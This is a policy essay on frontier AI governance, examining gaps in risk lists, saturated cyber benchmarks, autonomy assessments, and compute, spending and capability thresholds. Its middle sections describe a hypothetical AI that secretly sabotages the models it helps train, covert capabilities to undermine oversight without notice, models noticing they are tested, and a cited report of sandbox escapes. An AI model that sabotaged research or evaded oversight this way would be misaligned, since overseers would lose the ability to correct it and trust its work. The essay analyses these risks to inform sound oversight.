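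The low number of recorded fixes matters because the restriction could give defenders only limited time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Cyber testing could find the danger in Mythos because companies already knew to test for it. But Anthropic says the model's cyber abilities came from its general skill at coding and reasoning. It gives a similar explanation for a later model, Claude Opus 5, which it did not specifically train for cyber tasks. If general improvements can make a model much better at hacking, they might also make it much better at something dangerous that nobody tests for.

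A company that tested only for biological and chemical weapons risks, and not for cyber attacks, would have had little reason to hold Mythos Preview back. Anthropic judged that the model was more capable than its predecessors in biology and chemistry, but that it posed a similar risk from known weapons. It thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even after a general release.

Companies and lawmakers can extend their lists of risks. Meta added loss of control 14 months after publishing its first framework. It promises to review the framework at least once a year and holds workshops with experts to look for new threats. The EU Code goes further by requiring companies to search for risks beyond the four it specifies and to run open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behavior.

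Meta only lists a danger if it can simulate a scenario for it, so it will usually take longer to add the dangers that people understand least. For example, Meta describes how AI might direct a swarm of commercial drones to kill people, but doesn't make this a listed outcome because it considers its testing methods too undeveloped. If a model gained this ability this year, Meta would not have a finished test for it.

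Meta partly accounts for unforeseen risks by defining "critical" to include novel catastrophic risks that it can't adequately characterize or limit with current methods. The company can therefore act without a finished test, provided that somebody notices the risk. Some people would also use a broad measure of general ability as a catch-all. But Meta admits that "unknown unknowns" are always possible, and no list can fully rule them out.

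A list of risks can also become outdated between reviews. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They also warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of watching for developments at the frontier. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. If an unlisted ability improved as quickly as hacking has since then, it could go from negligible to serious between two scheduled reviews.

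A law that named its risks in advance could have the same weakness. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggests requiring developers to test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks". A defined set has the advantage that companies know what the law requires, but it would need a quick procedure for adding new risks, especially if automation made capabilities less predictable.

### Tests that strong models already pass

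Even in a listed domain, a test becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that strong models get nearly perfect scores. In each of ten trials, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic used. Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score. Judged by Cybench alone, the two models would seem equally good at hacking, but one scored more than five times as high as the other on the Firefox test.

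A saturated test still shows that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far the model exceeds it. This is a smaller problem for the first stage of Meta's cyber assessment, which exists to clear weak models quickly. But once every new model scores above 75%, the easy challenges no longer clear any of them, and evaluators have to run the slower, more realistic tests each time.

Those harder tests can also saturate quickly. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the AI Security Institute's other simulated attack, which involves industrial equipment. By mid-May, a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network attack in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The institute had already warned that simulations without defenders would soon be so easy that they could no longer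 distinguish between the most capable models. It planned new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

Evaluators can keep making harder tests, and so far they have done so in cybersecurity. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym as well as the Firefox test. Real software provides many difficult problems, and a computer can usually check whether an exploit works. Better tests will remain necessary because the models are still improving. Anthropic again reported better vulnerability discovery when it released Mythos 5.2 in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

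Biological capabilities are much harder to assess than cyber capabilities. Evaluators can't make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work, so they rely on indirect evidence. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Interpreting these results requires more judgment than interpreting a working exploit. Anthropic said its conclusion about novel weapons came "with substantial uncertainty".

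Anthropic assessed Opus 5 partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and applied the protections it already used for an earlier Opus model. Comparing similar models is a sensible way to save time, but any error in the assessment of Mythos 5 could carry over to Opus 5. Better evidence would probably require more trials with human participants, which take longer to organize than another hacking test. If automated research shortened the time between models, evaluators might have to rely on such comparisons more often.

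## Autonomy and loss-of-control assessments

Biological and cyber assessments mostly cover what people could do with a model, but Premise 2 also has to hold for harm that an AI system does by itself. Meta and the EU Code list this danger as loss of control, and other evaluators call it autonomy. Automated research seems to belong in this category because it means AI systems working with less human involvement. Whether an autonomy assessment would detect it depends on how the evaluators define autonomy.

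### Three meanings of autonomy

"Autonomy" can refer to at least three things an AI system might do:

1. survive and copy itself without people
2. act against its developers
3. do AI research unaided

To test whether a model could survive without people, evaluators can give it a small budget and a simulated account with a cloud provider, and tell it to set up a working copy of itself. Success would show that the model can do this, but finding out whether it would ever try requires a different kind of test.

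To test whether a model would act against its developers, evaluators have to observe it without telling it to misbehave. They put it in realistic situations where it could deceive people or damage their work, and they check whether the company would notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of this risk in agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

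In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5's research ability on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some centered on R&D. The model completed some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic employee.

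In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a July 2025 CSET workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues sort research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. AI can't automate all of AI research without those skills, so evaluators may see little evidence of full automation until shortly before it happens.

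### An obedient accelerator and a quiet saboteur

An AI system could make its developers' research ten times as fast while doing exactly what they ask, never lying to them or exceeding its permissions. Another could be a mediocre researcher that secretly sabotages the models it helps to train.

| Assessment | Obedient accelerator | Quiet saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving and copying itself | Might succeed if told to try | Probably fails to do it |
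| Acting against its developers | Nothing to find | Caught, if the test is sensitive enough |
| Doing AI research unaided | Depends on how much help it needs | Not capable enough |

An assessment of misbehavior can catch a model that commits sabotage, but it will miss one that speeds up AI research without misbehaving. The second model might raise concern in a test of self-copying, since copying itself takes engineering skill. The company would probably respond by guarding the model's weights more closely, which would not slow the research or give anyone more time to prepare for the results.

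Even a test of research ability could miss the accelerator if the threshold requires it to work unaided. Suppose engineering takes up 90% of the time on a project, and people spend the other 10% choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI did all the engineering almost instantly, the project would take a tenth as long:

speedup = 1 / (1 − share of time automated) = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. The AI in this example still needs people for the remaining 10% of the research, so a threshold like Amazon's, which requires AI that could replace human researchers, would not cover it. The speedup would be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power, but the same problem would remain.

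The calculation of misalignment risk in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, leads to a similar result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his blog, goes through the definitions. A computation inside a model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, and if it could influence what the model does. For each type of misalignment, the risk is a product of three factors:

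risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

If an accelerator is perfectly obedient, the first factor is zero, so the risk is zero however fast the research goes. This makes sense for a measure of misalignment, but someone has to measure research ability separately, as Anthropic does. According to Mowshowitz, an internal model that the report calls Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

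A defender of the downstream view can accept that a misbehavior test misses the accelerator. On this view, the accelerator hasn't hurt anyone, and evaluators will test whatever it helps to build. This position is consistent, but it depends entirely on premise 4.

It also overlooks the mistakes an obedient system could make. Anthropic's misalignment assessment deliberately leaves out sloppy code and honest errors. Mowshowitz objects that a model that isn't misaligned could still produce a misaligned successor by training it carelessly. He thinks most of the harm in the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in was similarly incidental. A company working at ten times the speed would have many more chances to make such mistakes and less time to find each one.

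### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" is meant for systems like the saboteur. A system reaches the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

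A model that is only a mediocre researcher could reach this threshold, because a moderate capacity is enough. Reliance and access also depend on how a company uses its model, so the company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more work and wider permissions, without making it more capable. This counts in favor of the downstream view, because such an assessment takes some account of automation even though it doesn't measure speed.

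Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Such systems could influence how their successors are trained and deployed, and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A system that successfully sabotaged this work could make a later model more dangerous and make it look safer than it is.

Ordinary research work provides opportunities for both. One employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Toner and colleagues add that companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, help with safety training and grade answers. Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment, and published the review as part of the Risk Report.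 The review was openly labeled, which makes it much less worrying than hidden influence, but it shows that AI already has a role in assessing its own safety.

Alongside the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be fairly simple and depend mostly on what the systems can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to need some combination of access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that their models lack the ability or inclination to commit sabotage.

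At the policy's separate threshold for automated R&D, Anthropic also wants risk assessments to consider whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research and analysis behind those assessments, and might be good at deception. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on misalignment but says it can't guarantee this.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

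Anthropic has become somewhat less confident that this risk is very low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the danger from the company's models in summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's individual arguments still supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it was less certain of them.

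Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. The company acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, many of its others fail.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public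 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight because Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's feedback.

METR's reason for agreeing with the "low" rating matters more to the downstream view than the rating itself. The argument that models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens as models improve, and automated research would produce better models sooner. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that developers will eventually need other arguments, based on safeguards and on how their models tend to behave. METR was reluctant to rely on those arguments for the July models, and if automation sped up progress,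 Anthropic would have less time to improve them.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and METR (2026) warned in March that this could have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehavior, so METR thought there might be more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Outsiders have no such evidence for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Autonomy assessments are the right tool for catching a model that commits sabotage, but today's assessments might not catch a skilled saboteur.

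### Less oversight as people delegate more

The company's own researchers might notice a saboteur that the tests missed, but Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as AI takes on more of the research. People could in principle check everything AI systems contribute, though researchers already find it hard to fully understand what today's systems produce. With more automation, less of the work would be in a form people can follow, and they would have less time to review it. Competition would push companies to automate quickly even if they disliked the consequences.

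Like Clymer and colleagues, several people at the workshop raised the more speculative danger that AI agents with unwanted goals could exploit automated research. Such goals might arise by accident during training, or a malicious person might introduce them.

An obedient accelerator could make a saboteur working alongside it harder to find if it produced more code and experiments than people could read. It would still pass every test of its own behavior, because the danger comes from the amount of work people have to supervise.

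Oversight may not decline this far. Toner and colleagues describe several ways automation could go. In the most extreme, AI takes over a growing share of the research until it is a thousand times as productive as people working alone, and human understanding of the process falls toward zero. In another, tasks that AI can't do continue to hold back progress, so people stay closely involved. In a third, research moves very quickly but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. This is encouraging because it suggests that fast research and human involvement could go together, although people can be essential to a project without understanding most of what the AI does.

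The workshop didn't settle which of these forecasts is most likely. New evidence may not settle it soon either, because people who expect rapid progress can treat a current weakness as a software problem that someone will soon fix, while people who expect a plateau can reply that AI has automated only the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. The forecasts come from a day-and-a-half meeting, and nobody there measured how oversight changed inside a company.

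### Including research ability in autonomy

The simplest way to fix the autonomy category would be to broaden it, so that a model that could greatly speed up AI research would need extra precautions even if it never misbehaved. Meta already does something like this by putting research automation under loss of control. The test would have to count help given to human researchers as well as research the model does unaided, or it would still miss a model that does 90% of the work alongside human researchers.

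Some defenders might argue that the repair is unnecessary because a model good enough to speed up research tenfold would probably be good at many other things, so a biological or cyber assessment would catch it anyway. At the CSET workshop, some experts found it obvious that an AI highly capable at AI research would succeed in many other fields. Others thought it would first need costly new data, or slow trial and error, in each field. If the second group is right, the model might pass the biological tests, although the world would also have more time before its research had large effects outside AI companies.

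The broader definition would be useful, but adopting it means accepting that a model can need special precautions because of what it does for AI research, even if it is obedient and no help to a terrorist. The downstream view was supposed to make that separate category unnecessary. Calling the category "autonomy" doesn't remove it, because a model that accelerates research and a model that commits sabotage need different tests and safeguards. Monitoring for deception could expose sabotage but would find nothing wrong with an obedient model that accelerates research. Protecting that model from theft and assessing more frequently the systems it helps to build would be more useful.

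The defender doesn't have to concede everything, because a regulator could use a test of research ability without limiting how fast AI progresses.

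## Compute thresholds

Premise 3 of the downstream view is that thresholds bring every dangerous system into scope. A good test for bioweapons or sabotage doesn't help much if companies aren't required to run it. Laws on frontier AI mostly use training compute to decide which companies have duties, but as algorithms improve, an equally dangerous model can be trained with less compute and fall below the threshold.

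### How developers count operations

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Only the total matters, however long training takes. For a typical language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer can also estimate the total from its hardware. If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

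The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives several reasons why lawmakers like compute as a measure, besides developers knowing it in advance. Regulators can verify it fairly easily, it is hard to manipulate, and it tracks performance more closely than parameter count or dataset size does. The drawback is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

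### The legal lines

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold itself.

American lawmakers have generally preferred a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reporting at 10²⁶, or at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US bills often add a test of computing cost or revenue, and concludes that the EU rules cover more models than any current state law.

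The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses 10²⁶. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the revised version as one of three serious frontier AI bills as of early December.

The July text counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to teach a model to predict text, then another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, though neither stage does alone. Counting the later stages matters more than it used to. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, most people assumed that about 99% of training compute went into the first stage. *Entity-Based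 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%, and many expected the share to grow.

How much a developer has to do under the July text also depends on money, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out:

| Developer | Test, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
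| Frontier | Trained, or began training, a model above 10²⁶ (at any time) | Report on new models and on serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

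Development spending includes research, so the higher tiers partly reflect work that the compute count leaves out. But they apply only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. A company could spend $20 billion on automated research and have none of these duties if it kept every model below 10²⁶ operations.

### How a fixed line erodes

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the computation needed for a given capability shrinks accordingly:

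operations needed after t years = operations needed today ÷ gᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. The compute required would fall below the EU threshold after about 25 months.

Now suppose that raw training compute also triples each year. Effective compute then grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, a company would make two years of progress in one, and effective compute would grow by 9 × 9 = 81 times. Faster research doesn't build data centers or make chips any sooner, at least at first, so suppose that raw compute still only triples. Efficiency would have to supply the rest:

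81 ÷ 3 = 27 times a year

After one year, the same capability would need 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well under half the EU threshold. The compute needed would fall below that threshold after about eight months.

In this example, doubling the overall pace makes the threshold erode three times as fast, because a 27-fold efficiency gain in one year equals three years of 3-fold gains. The more that acceleration comes from better methods instead of bigger training runs, the worse a compute threshold works.

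These growth rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, lists three estimates that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei's 2025 guess was about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates about 3 times a year, based on how fast the price of using open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) fell after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. This last figure measures the cost of running a model, so it may not apply to training.

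Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more". It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The average gain was about 60× per year with subjective weights on the different levels, and the median was about 16×.

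| Efficiency gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after one year | Months until below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, fast case | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| 27× | Illustrative doubling of total progress | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 |

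If MIRI's figures are roughly right, the compute needed for a given capability could fall from the American threshold to below the European one within a year, even if progress doesn't accelerate further. But the figures measure how quickly others catch up with an existing capability, so the leading companies' own methods may not improve that fast.

### Who escapes

The largest developers will probably stay above all of these thresholds, because they tend to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to rebuild last year's model with less compute. If a company's best model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year and its training compute triples, the next one will take 6 × 10²⁶. This strongly supports premise 3, because new dangers are likely to appear first in the largest companies' best models, as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability did.

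Companies that follow the leading developers are more likely to escape the thresholds. *Legal Considerations* estimated that training with more than 10²⁶ operations would have cost more than $100 million at the time. If it cost exactly $100 million and efficiency then rose 27-fold in a year, a follower could reach the same capability for about $4 million. Many more companies could afford this, and neither the EU presumption nor the American threshold would apply to them.

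A compute threshold is better at catching a danger when it first appears than when it spreads. Defenders of these thresholds can argue that followers only reach capabilities that the leaders' models already have, and that by then evaluators have tested those models and governments know what to expect. This knowledge helps somewhat, but the safeguards on a leader's model don't protect anyone from a follower's model.

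Small developers may also gain less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the thesis that most of the measured progress comes from a handful of algorithms that help more in larger training runs. In its hypothetical example, an algorithm doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations but increases it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A university group with a few chips might hardly notice the improvement, but a company training at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still below the American threshold, could benefit greatly.

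Leading companies' smaller models can also fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which were probably both below 10²⁶. The o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Developers can also distill a large model by training a small one on its outputs. Much of the small model's ability might then come from computation that nobody counts toward its total. The definition in the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't make clear whether distillation would count as modifying the large model or training a new one.

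Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working together in parallel is less dangerous than a single large one. To regulate each model separately by its training compute is to assume that such a system is less dangerous.

Some gains in ability come after training. Reasoning models such as o1 do better on many tasks when they have more computing power and time to answer a question. Developers can also give a model new tools or connect it to other software. None of this adds to training compute, so a model can become more capable without any change in its legal status.

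The July text also leaves out specialized models. It covers only foundation models, which learn from broad data and suit a wide range of tasks. A model built only to design viruses would fall outside it at any size, whereas Biden's order had a separate compute threshold for biology.

### Computation spent on research

A training threshold also leaves out most of the computation that automated research would use. Before a company trains a major model, its researchers run many smaller experiments to find out what works. If AI agents do this research, the company needs computing power to run the agents too.

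A company might use 10²⁷ operations to run experiments and automated AI researchers, discover a much better training method, and then train its next model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The company would have used more than ten times the American threshold in total, but the model's training compute would be only half the threshold. Research compute can reduce the training compute that a capability needs, so a threshold might detect less of the automated research as that research becomes more successful.

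Running AI researchers is also getting cheaper. If the estimate in *The Price of Progress* held for research agents, a company could triple the number it runs every year, on the same chips and at the same level of ability. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would become 90,000 in a year without any new training run. The company's research could therefore speed up a great deal before it trained anything that would count toward a compute threshold.

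Testing the resulting model answers this objection only if the model exceeds the compute threshold, and research that reduces the compute needed for training makes that less likely. The agents doing the research are also AI systems that could cause harm, though they would be covered if they ran on a model above the threshold and the law's duties extended to internal use.

### Moving the line, or counting more

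The obvious fix is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. The July text of the FRONTIER Act directs the regulator to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account, but only allows it to raise the threshold. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who otherwise praises the bill, wants the regulator to be able to raise or lower it.

One reason to raise the threshold is that, as computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁶ operations, including some whose models are well behind the frontier and pose little danger. A regulator with limited staff could spend its time on them, and lowering the threshold would make this worse. In drafting SB 1047, which was vetoed, California lawmakers wavered between this problem and that of missing efficient newcomers. A version from May 2024 also covered models likely to perform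 as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, which would have included efficient newcomers. The final version dropped that clause and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted them.

The regulator would also have to know how fast to lower the threshold. If it assumed that efficiency triples each year, it would set the threshold at 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year. If efficiency had actually risen 27 times, that threshold would be nine times too high. The July text requires a review at least every two years, and any change takes effect 180 days later. Two years of 27-fold gains would cut the computation needed for the same capability from 10²⁶ to about 1.4 × 10²³. The EU's power to designate individual models is more useful because officials can respond to a particular model without first agreeing on a rate of progress, although they would still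 have to notice the model.

Counting all the computation that contributes to a model would close more of the gaps, but Ball and Ramakrishnan show how hard it would be to decide what counts. Developers use AI to generate training data, and that computation could count toward the total. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. A model might eventually keep learning while people use it, in which case training would never end.

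The hardest case for compute thresholds is automated research. A model above the threshold might help discover a new design, which the company then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers could treat the second model as covered because a covered model helped design it. But people and smaller models may have contributed too, and the second model might help design a third. After a few rounds, almost everything the company made would descend from a covered model in some way.

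A simpler option would be to count all the computation a company uses for AI development in a year, without dividing it among models. The total would include computation used for experiments and by AI researchers, and the company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting its work into smaller runs. However, the rule would then apply to the developer rather than to any one product. The draft SAFE AI Act moves in this direction. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let a federal agency require companies to keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could presumably include research compute.

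### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies based on how much they spend. In their sample wording, a law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would then cover all of that company's work, including its small models, experiments and AI agents.

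A spending threshold has practical advantages over a compute threshold. Few companies spend enough to meet it, and the list of those companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Legislators without technical training can understand it more easily. A high spending threshold also exempts startups.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. US law regulates many financial firms according to their size, because their products change quickly and a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve medicines one by one, but medicines take years to develop, and a drug that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does. If AI development is more like banking, the downstream view is attractive because of a misleading comparison with drug approval.

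A defender of the downstream view could still accept a spending test that only decides who has to assess their models, since the assessments themselves could stay the same. But Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover a developer's activities too, such as how it protects algorithmic secrets. Someone who stole a very efficient training method could build a powerful model elsewhere, and no test of the original company's models would reveal that risk. Rules about such secrets regulate the research as well as its products.

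King points out that the top tier of the developer test in the July text requires both high revenue and high spending, so a research company with nothing to sell yet could spend well over $10 billion and avoid that tier. He suggests that either one should be enough. That would close the gap only for companies that train above the compute threshold of 10²⁶.

Regulating developers by their spending is least effective against companies that catch up with the leaders cheaply. A company that does so for $4 million falls far below a $1 billion spending threshold, and a threshold low enough to include it would also cover thousands of harmless businesses. Compute thresholds have the same problem, because a sufficiently efficient developer needs little compute or money. To identify such a developer's model, a regulator would need some evidence of what the model can do.

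## General capability thresholds

An efficient developer can stay below any limit on computing power or spending, so the natural fix for premise 3 is a threshold on capability itself. A general capability threshold would apply to every model that reached a set level of ability, whether its developer used a larger training run, a better algorithm or thousands of AI agents doing research. California lawmakers tried a rough version of this in the clause of SB 1047 that they later dropped.

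In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press. Even a leading developer's best models may therefore fall below the American compute threshold, and a rule that applied that threshold to each model separately would miss them.

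A general threshold also gives some protection against dangers that nobody has listed. A company that had never thought of testing for hacking might still have noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable. It would then have known to examine the model more closely, but not which dangers to test for.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

A single benchmark makes a poor threshold because it eventually saturates. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

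An aggregate index gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does so with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which borrows from the statistics of school exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

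A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose the slope a is 0.2 and two models are 20 and 30 points above the difficulty of an easy benchmark. They score 98.2% and 99.8%, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes them. On a benchmark that is 25 points harder, the same models score 27% and 73%. Researchers estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known results. The online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that not every model has to take every benchmark, so evaluators can add harder tests as the old ones saturate.

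Epoch sets its scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its data suggest that a threshold on the index would catch the followers that compute thresholds miss. GPT-5 was the first model to reach 150, in August 2025. By the end of July 2026, Epoch had scored models from ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines, at 150 or higher. A legal threshold of 150 would have covered all ten, however little computing power they had used. But the best public model was above 162 by then, so the regulator would have had to decide whether models at 150 still deserved the same attention as in 2025.

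The scores are also imprecise. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch's data, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress. A developer whose model scored slightly above a threshold could reasonably dispute the result.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a measure that doesn't depend on exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, which is training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Evaluators record the probability p that it gave to the token that actually did. For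 N tokens:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1. Developers often report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, or about 1.04 in this example.

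OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In perplexity, that is a fall from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small drop in loss can accompany an enormous gain in ability, so it would matter a great deal exactly where a limit was set.

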